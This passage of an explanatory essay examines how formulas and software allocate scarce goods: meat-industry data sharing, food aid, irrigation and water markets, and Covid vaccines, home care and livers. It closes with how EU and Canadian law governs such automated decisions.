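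According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. The company also compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking studies, which can help firms cut costs. This comparison is a reasonable defence of the cost reports, since managers who learn that their plant uses too much energy can fix the problem, but it is less convincing for a report that showed a firm how much more it could charge. The judge refused to rule for Agri Stats without a trial.

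The parties settled on 7 May 2026, shortly before the trial was due to start. Under the proposed judgment, Agri Stats must:

- stop selling reports on prices;
- report most figures on production, costs and labour only as averages for the industry or for a quarter of it;
- use data that are at least 45 days old on average, and wait at least 90 days before it reports figures that reflect a decision about production;
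- offer most of its remaining reports to meat buyers and other interested purchasers on fair terms;
- pay for an outside monitor, who will normally serve for seven years.

In the example, expansion becomes profitable again with a 90-day wait but not with a 45-day wait. The real break-even point will vary by meat, but the example suggests why the government wanted a longer delay for production figures than for others.

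The judgment becomes final only if the court finds it to be in the public interest after a public comment period. *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026) opened that period in June. Agri Stats has had to follow the judgment's terms since May under a separate court order. In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly campaign group, called the outcome "a slap on the wrist" because it lets the company stay in business.

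The proposed judgment is meant to change conduct, so buyers who want compensation have to bring their own cases. In September a judge approved a settlement in which Agri Stats agreed to further reforms (Vickers, *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers' US pork price-fixing claims*, 2026). In November another judge approved settlements worth about $90 million in a case over turkey prices (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026). Some turkey buyers can take claims against Tyson and another company to trial, although the judge cleared other defendants (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*).

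Agri Stats did this without AI, and WilmerHale contrasts Agri Stats' reports with RealPage's algorithm for recommending rents. Every processor kept the right to set its own output and prices, and no company bought another, so neither a list of owners nor a list of decision rights would have revealed the problem. Regulators would face a similar question if a platform gave the same processors automatic price recommendations, and they would probably have less time to answer it.

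### Rations and routes at the World Food Programme

Pooling information can also make food cheaper for the people who need it most. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, uses a program called Optimus to plan purchases and deliveries. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters et al., 2021) describes its mathematical model. For each month of an operation, the model chooses the foods in the ration, their sources, the delivery routes, and whether people receive food or money to buy it.

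The advantage comes from making these choices together. Suppose a camp needs 1,000 tonnes of either split peas or beans, which are equally nutritious. Peas cost $400 a tonne at the port and another $200 to truck inland, while local beans cost $550 delivered. A purchasing office that looks only at the price of food buys the peas, and even after a transport office finds the cheapest lorries, the total is $600,000. A model that covers both steps would select the beans, saving $50,000.

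The usual version of the model minimizes total cost, subject to constraints that include a nutritional target, port and warehouse capacity, and delivery times. Planners can also limit how much the ration may change, since people may sell or throw away food they do not know how to cook. Peters and colleagues report that the model cut the cost of WFP's operation in Iraq by 12 percent while supplying 98 percent of the nutritional targets. WFP has reported total savings of more than $150 million from several of its analytical tools. These are the agency's own estimates, and they depend on assumptions about what its staff would have done without the software.

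Somebody had to judge that 98 percent was enough in Iraq. Optimus produces several plans, and WFP's staff and managers choose one, within limits that donors set when they pay for a particular food or region. The families who eat the rations can complain to the agency, but they do not choose the objective. Neither do the clients of the Pittsburgh food charity whose sharing rule *WeBuildAI* describes.

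WFP also depends on outside software companies. In 2019 it announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American data company that works for military and intelligence agencies. Dozens of privacy and human rights groups objected. WFP replied that Palantir would not have access to data identifying the people WFP helped. The dispute was about who might see the agency's data, and nobody suggested that Palantir would decide who received food aid.

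### Canal gates that adjust themselves

Orchards need water on time. In a traditional irrigation system, staff drive along the canals and set each gate by hand. If they let in too little water, the last farm on the canal goes short, so they tend to let in too much, and the surplus flows out at the end of the canal.

Automated gates solve this by measuring the water continuously. The level in a stretch of canal changes according to a simple rule:

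change in level = (water in − water out) ÷ surface area

A stretch of canal 5 kilometres long and 10 metres wide has a surface of 50,000 square metres. If a farmer starts to draw 10 megalitres (10,000 cubic metres) a day from it and nothing else changes, the level falls by 20 centimetres a day. A sensor detects the fall, and the gate upstream opens until it lets in another 10 megalitres a day. That lowers the level in the stretch above, whose gate opens in turn, and so on up to the reservoir. The system can also send the farmer's order upstream in advance so that the gates open before the level drops.

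The Australian company Rubicon Water developed such a system with engineers at the University of Melbourne, and it now controls much of the largest irrigation district in the state of Victoria. The state's project to modernise the district ended in 2020 and cost about A$2 billion. Official figures put the savings at 429 gigalitres of water a year. The gates account for only part of that, because the project also installed new meters and closed many old channels. Ministers decided who would benefit, and for the first stage they planned to divide the saved water equally between irrigators, the environment and the city of Melbourne.

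Farmers still decide when to order water and how much, up to the amount in their accounts. The software checks whether the canal has room and may offer a later time. When too many people want water at once, each farm's "delivery share", a right that the owner pays for every year, determines how much of the flow it gets. The gates move according to conventional feedback equations that engineers wrote and tuned, and operators in a control room can take over any gate. There is little public evidence that machine learning is used to decide who gets water from a large canal network. Automation has still moved work from people on the canal bank to a control room, so farmers with a problem now phone a call centre instead of the person who used to open their gate.

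### Buying and selling water in the Murray–Darling Basin

The canals in northern Victoria draw on the Murray–Darling Basin, a river system that covers about a seventh of Australia and has one of the world's largest water markets. An irrigator there may own an entitlement, a lasting right to a share of the available water. During the season, state officials announce how much water each type of entitlement will receive. If they announce 60 percent, an entitlement of 100 megalitres gives its owner 60 megalitres to use, sell, or keep for later under certain rules.

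Suppose such rights exist in the imaginary irrigation district, and the orchard starts with rights to 10 of the 100 units of water, the rice growers with 60 and the village with 30. At a price of $2 a unit, the orchard buys 40 units from the rice growers and 30 from the village. The resulting allocation is the same as in the first computer plan, and the village again has no water. But the rice growers now receive $80 and the village $60, and each sale needed the seller's consent. The market therefore addresses the rice growers' complaint better than the plan did. It does not guarantee that villagers have water to drink, which Australian law deals with separately by giving critical human needs the highest priority.

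Irrigators trade water mostly through brokers and online exchanges, which list offers and match buyers with sellers. A state authority must approve each transfer and enter it in a register. It must also enforce limits on trade between valleys, because a river channel can hold only a limited flow. At the Barmah Choke, for instance, the Murray is so narrow that large summer deliveries would flood the surrounding forest.

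The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, examined these markets after farmers complained during a severe drought. Its final report, published in 2021, valued the trade at about A$1.8 billion a year and called for comprehensive reform. Brokers worked with little regulation, and some had conflicts of interest, such as trading for themselves as well as for clients. Few rules prevented market manipulation, and no single body watched for it. The states kept incompatible registers, in which many trades had a recorded price of zero. For some, zero was correct because the water moved between accounts with the same owner, but others were missing a price, so a grower looking up recent sales could not tell what water was worth. The ACCC did not establish that investors had manipulated prices, though the poor records made this hard to check.

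Speed also gave some traders more power than others. Suppose there is a limit on how much water can move between two valleys, and water costs $100 a megalitre more in one than in the other. If the limit rises by 1,000 megalitres, the traders who apply first can make up to $100,000. The states generally took applications in the order they arrived, which favoured professional traders who watched the market all day. The ACCC also criticised trading rules that ignored the physical effects of moving water. Some of the water sold from one valley to another can evaporate on the way, and delivering it in summer can erode the river banks, but the buyer does not pay for either.

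The ACCC recommended an independent agency to oversee the whole market. In 2022 the federal government's adviser, Daryl Quinlivan, proposed dividing the work among existing bodies instead, and Parliament largely followed his plan in the Restoring Our Rivers Act of 2023. The Act provides for a compulsory code of conduct for brokers, stronger bans on market manipulation and insider trading, and common standards for trading data. The ACCC polices conduct, and the Bureau of Meteorology collects and publishes market information. The changes take effect in stages because states and exchanges have had to rebuild their record-keeping first.

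| Decision | What is automated | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How much water each entitlement receives | Models estimate storage and river flows | State officials, under published rules |
| Who buys and sells, and at what price | Exchanges match offers | Irrigators, investors and brokers |
| Whether a trade may go ahead | Software can check balances and limits | State authorities |
| When water reaches the farm | Gates adjust the flow | The irrigator who orders it, within the canal's capacity |

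None of these steps depends on AI, and the ACCC's main complaints concerned brokers, records and rules written by people. Forecasting models may still give an advantage to traders who can afford them. Better public data will let an almond grower see the same prices from yesterday as an investment fund, but the fund can also pay analysts to predict next month's allocation, while the grower may have only hours to decide whether to sell.

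## Case reports: public allocation formulas that failed, and what the law requires

Irrigators in the Murray–Darling Basin know which officials announce their water allocations, even if they dislike them. People who lose out under a formula often have to find out first that it exists. Some of the best-documented failures are in health care, where formulas allocated vaccines, hours of home care and donated livers. Like water in a drought, these were scarce, and the people who went without could not easily get them elsewhere.

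### Stanford's first vaccines

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, had to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. It ranked staff with a formula that combined age, facts about each person's job and public health guidance, according to STAT's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020). The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reports that scores ran from 0 to 3.48.

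Stanford chose only seven of its about 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treated many of its Covid patients, to receive its first 5,000 vaccines. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* found that higher-ranking doctors with less risk of catching the virus from patients had been chosen ahead of them.

The residents blamed two inputs, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). They scored zero for "location" because they had no assigned one, such as a nursing unit, and they received fewer points because they were young. Suppose a simplified formula gives 0.01 points per year of age and up to 1 point for the infection rate in a person's department. A resident aged 30 who works on the Covid ward scores only 0.3, because her record lists no ward. A professor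 aged 60 who has worked from home since March scores 0.6 for age and 0.4 for his department, a total of 1.0. If the hospital added her ward to her record, at 0.9 points, her score would rise to 1.2 and she would rank above him.

The chief residents wrote that hospital leaders knew of the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the plan before releasing it on Thursday, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Managers blamed the algorithm, whereas in the accidents Elish studied, the nearest human was blamed. The residents replied that people were responsible for overseeing the algorithm.

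Frontline residents protested on Friday, and Stanford's leaders apologised. A spokesperson then took "complete responsibility" for the errors, according to The Verge's *Stanford algorithm decided to vaccinate only seven of its frontline COVID-19 workers* (2020). Stanford dropped the formula and gave more doses to frontline residents. It expected nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the month, so the mistake would probably have delayed most residents' vaccinations by weeks at most, but they would have been working on Covid wards during that time.

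### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, which lets many of them stay out of nursing homes. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their judgement to set that person's hours of care. The state then adopted an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and the program used some of the answers to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours.

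The federal government had approved the state's new programme on the understanding that it would use "an objective tool", according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. But an objective tool can still be based on the wrong questions. For example, one assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, because the foot was missing.

People who sued the state said the change cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The average cut across the whole programme was probably smaller, since people with large cuts had the most reason to sue. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said about half of those eligible lost hours, according to KHOZ's *Lawsuit for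 in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*. Officials said many others gained hours, but *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that recipients complained the state could not produce data on gains or losses.

The first successful challenges concerned procedure. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the department had not given people adequate notice of the change (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). The litigation also showed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

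After Griffen's order, the department issued an emergency rule and kept using the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that ruling by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. The state also could not easily return to the old method. The same newspaper's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal official wrote that the state could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours.

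Arkansas replaced the formula at the start of 2019, but disputes over lost care continued. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). The courts had made the state explain and formally adopt its rule, but had not decided how many hours of help a person with cerebral palsy should receive.

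### Britain's donated livers

About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver at any time. In March 2018 the public body that manages donations, NHS Blood and Transplant, introduced a national scheme for most livers from donors who had died in hospital after losing all brain function. For each available liver, a program calculates a score for every suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as follows:

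transplant benefit score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

Both terms count only the next five years. According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score normally gets the first offer.

The five-year limit can reverse the ranking. Suppose a woman of 30 would live two years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a man of 65 would live six months without one and ten years with one. A transplant would give her 28 more years and him nine and a half. But the score counts only the first five years, in which she gains three years and he gains four and a half, so he gets the liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years as one of the scheme's aims, but the score leaves out most of the years a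 young patient could gain.

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia, Webb and colleagues modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from a Scottish transplant unit. Liver disease was equally severe in the younger and older groups, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high.

| Median prediction, in days over five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
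|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all the difference comes from the first row. Older patients may well die sooner without a transplant, but Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may make the predictions less accurate. Many younger patients had to be very severely ill to reach a score at which an offer was likely, while an older patient could reach it before meeting the usual minimum for a transplant.

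Patients could not see this from their own medical records. One of them, Sarah Meredith, noticed the effect of age when she tried an online calculator that reproduced the score, made by a surgeon who studied the algorithm (AI Snake Oil, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The surgeon and other researchers had reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, The Lancet, 2023) a different fault, that the score could predict that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than a similar patient without cancer.

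The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. The formula does not explain the whole gap, because younger patients already waited longer before 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that the system saves lives. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after the change and that death rates became similar across age groups. The cancer prediction looks like an error, but whether the treatment of age is wrong depends partly on the formula's objective. A doctor could defend it as a way to prevent deaths this year, but not as a way to add as many years of life as possible.

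No individual took the blame, and change has been slow. A committee reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in young adulthood, responded in *NLOS*. It endorses the committee's main proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, let patients appeal, and provide a tool for calculating scores. The charity also notes that the scheme's managers had left agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that the review then moved to implementation under two leaders, one of whom, Ian Rowe, co-wrote the 2023 letter.

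### Protest, lawsuits and outside analysis

| Case | Formula introduced | Main route to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford vaccines | December 2020 | Protest | Formula dropped within days |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | Lawsuits | Formula replaced in 2019 |
| UK livers | March 2018 | Outside analysis and press reports | Review completed in 2025, redesign to follow |

Protest worked fastest, but the residents had unusual advantages. They worked in the same buildings, could compare their results within hours, and did work the hospital urgently needed. Someone who needs help to get out of bed cannot easily organise a demonstration. Lawsuits gave home-care recipients some power over the state, but the suits depended on free lawyers and on Arkansas's failure to give proper notice in 2015. With proper notice, the same cuts would have been harder to challenge.

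Outside researchers found the kind of fault that individuals are least likely to notice. A patient who waits eight months for a liver cannot tell whether she is unlucky or whether the formula disadvantages everyone her age. But the researchers could not order a change, so patients had to wait for the agency to act.

None of these formulas was a large machine-learning system. Stanford's was a set of rules, according to BigDATAwire (2020). Arkansas's sorted people by their answers, and the liver score uses conventional survival statistics. Much of the secrecy came from the institutions, so an explainable model would have helped little unless they explained it. Stanford's leaders could have shown residents the one slide that explained the formula, and Arkansas could have counted how many people lost hours. Even for livers, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) complained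 that the weight given to each variable was unclear.

Case reports cannot show how often public allocation formulas fail, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed. They probably also make organised victims look more common than they are. Suppose faulty formulas harm 20 organised groups and 200 sets of scattered individuals, and reporters learn of half the organised groups but only one in fifty of the sets of individuals. They will write about ten organised groups and four sets of individuals, although harm to scattered individuals is ten times as common. Formulas that work well also attract few reporters, so case reports cannot establish whether people would have done better without the formulas.

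### What the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, whose developers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. Two high-risk categories seem relevant to allocation: safety components in critical infrastructure, and systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits and services.

The infrastructure category includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit it to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and are used by organisations that a member state has identified as critical. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. A program that decides which village gets water is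 therefore not normally high-risk, although one that monitors water pressure can be.

The European Commission's examples for electricity are equally restrictive. One is a program that forecasts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could lead to poor dispatch and affect the stability of supply, but it still puts the program outside the category because it sees no direct link between it and the potential harm.

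The term "safety component" can arguably be read more widely. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a program can also count as one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody designed it for safety. An optimiser that shut off a hospital's water because of a bug might meet that test. The irrigation district's program probably would not, because it was working correctly when its first plan left the village dry.

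The category for public services is broader. It covers AI systems that evaluate a person's eligibility for benefits or grant, reduce or withdraw them, and the Commission's examples include a system that allocates limited home-care hours. The Commission also counts benefits that help people get access to water and energy. If a city used AI to decide which households received help with their water bills, the system would be high-risk, but the same software probably would not be if the city used it to divide a reservoir between two towns, unless it also had a safety function.

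As datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, even a system in a high-risk category must first meet the Act's definition of AI. Systems that only apply rules written by people generally don't meet it. An Arkansas-style formula in the EU could therefore fall outside the Act even if it did exactly what the Commission's home-care example describes. The liver score is more likely to count as AI because its designers estimated its weights from patient records, but conventional statistics are close to the boundary of the definition.

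Under the draft, a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. This would matter for a platform whose staff click "approve" on every plan, but only if the platform's purpose were on the list.

The Act also exempts infrastructure systems from two of its most useful duties for people who lose out. For most other high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them, and a person whom a decision seriously harms can ask for an explanation of the system's role. So even if a regulator classified a water optimiser as a safety component, the Act would not give the village a right to know why it had no water.

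The rules for both categories apply from 2 December 2027, after a 16-month delay. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). An agency that starts using an AI tool for home-care hours in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the high-risk rules apply.

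The details could still change. The European Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

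### Decisions about one person and decisions about a region

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another possible route. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can at least demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result.

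A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA, a German company, calculates a person's credit score, that can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a home-care formula that in practice set the hours could fall under Article 22 even if an official signed every letter. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 does not require the formula to be AI.

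A choice between regions or crops fits the article much less well. Suppose a river authority uses a program to send 60 units of water to one valley and 40 to another. The program may contain figures for soil, rainfall and crop prices but no personal data. The decision seriously affects a rice grower in the second valley, but the program does not process her data or evaluate her. Farms that are companies have no rights under the GDPR.

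She would have a better case if the program cut her own supply because of her payment record. A household might also have a case if a company chose it for a power cut based on the household's past electricity consumption. A two-hour delay in charging a car is unlikely to be significant enough. Article 22 is therefore more useful to someone a program singles out than to thousands of people harmed by a general rule.

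The remedy also applies to only one person at a time. If a reviewer gives one patient a higher place on the liver list, somebody else moves down, and the weights stay the same for the next patient. A reviewer can correct an error in one record, such as the missing ward in a Stanford record, but only someone with authority over the whole scheme can change a disputed five-year limit.

### Canada's duty to assess and explain

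Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to covering such schemes. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, introduced it in 2019 and last revised it substantially in June 2025. Existing systems had until June 2026 to meet the new requirements. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions, including rules-based systems and regression, so it would cover a formula like Arkansas's whether or not anyone called it AI.

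Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels, and publish the results. The level depends on how serious and how reversible the effects may be, including effects on the health and economic interests of communities and on the sustainability of ecosystems. The assessment suits a water plan better than Article 22 does, because an official has to consider the village and the river even if the program holds no data about any villager.

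The duties increase with the level. Departments must tell people that a system is in use, explain decisions to them, test for bias and offer a way to challenge the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Such an assessment might have led Stanford to ask which groups of staff had blank entries, although a questionnaire does not guarantee an honest answer.

The evidence on compliance is incomplete. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tested. At the time, the federal government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Departments did not necessarily break the rules in all the other cases. Treasury Board officials replied that many tools make no administrative decisions and that others predate the directive. But departments judge for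 themselves whether the directive applies, so an outsider cannot easily check whether they were right to leave a tool out.

Enforcement is also mostly internal. Senior officials answer to the Treasury Board for compliance, and the directive creates no regulator that a farmer could complain to. It binds federal departments, but provinces run most health care and regulate much of the water and electricity supply. A private platform falls outside the directive unless a department uses the platform to make its own decisions. Britain's planned load control licence would cover private companies, but it would not require them to state what their software maximises.

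Canadian courts can require reasons for decisions about individuals but have been more reluctant to require them for general policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal cabinet did not have to give an Inuit organisation a hearing before deciding its appeal over Bell Canada's telephone rates. A community that objected to a general water formula could face a similar obstacle. Texas customers' claims also failed on legal grounds, including immunity.

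The public notice and comment that Griffen enforced in Arkansas suits general formulas better because it happens before anyone has lost a benefit. But Arkansas kept its formula through an emergency rule before that process was complete, and a drought would give a water agency a plausible reason to do the same.
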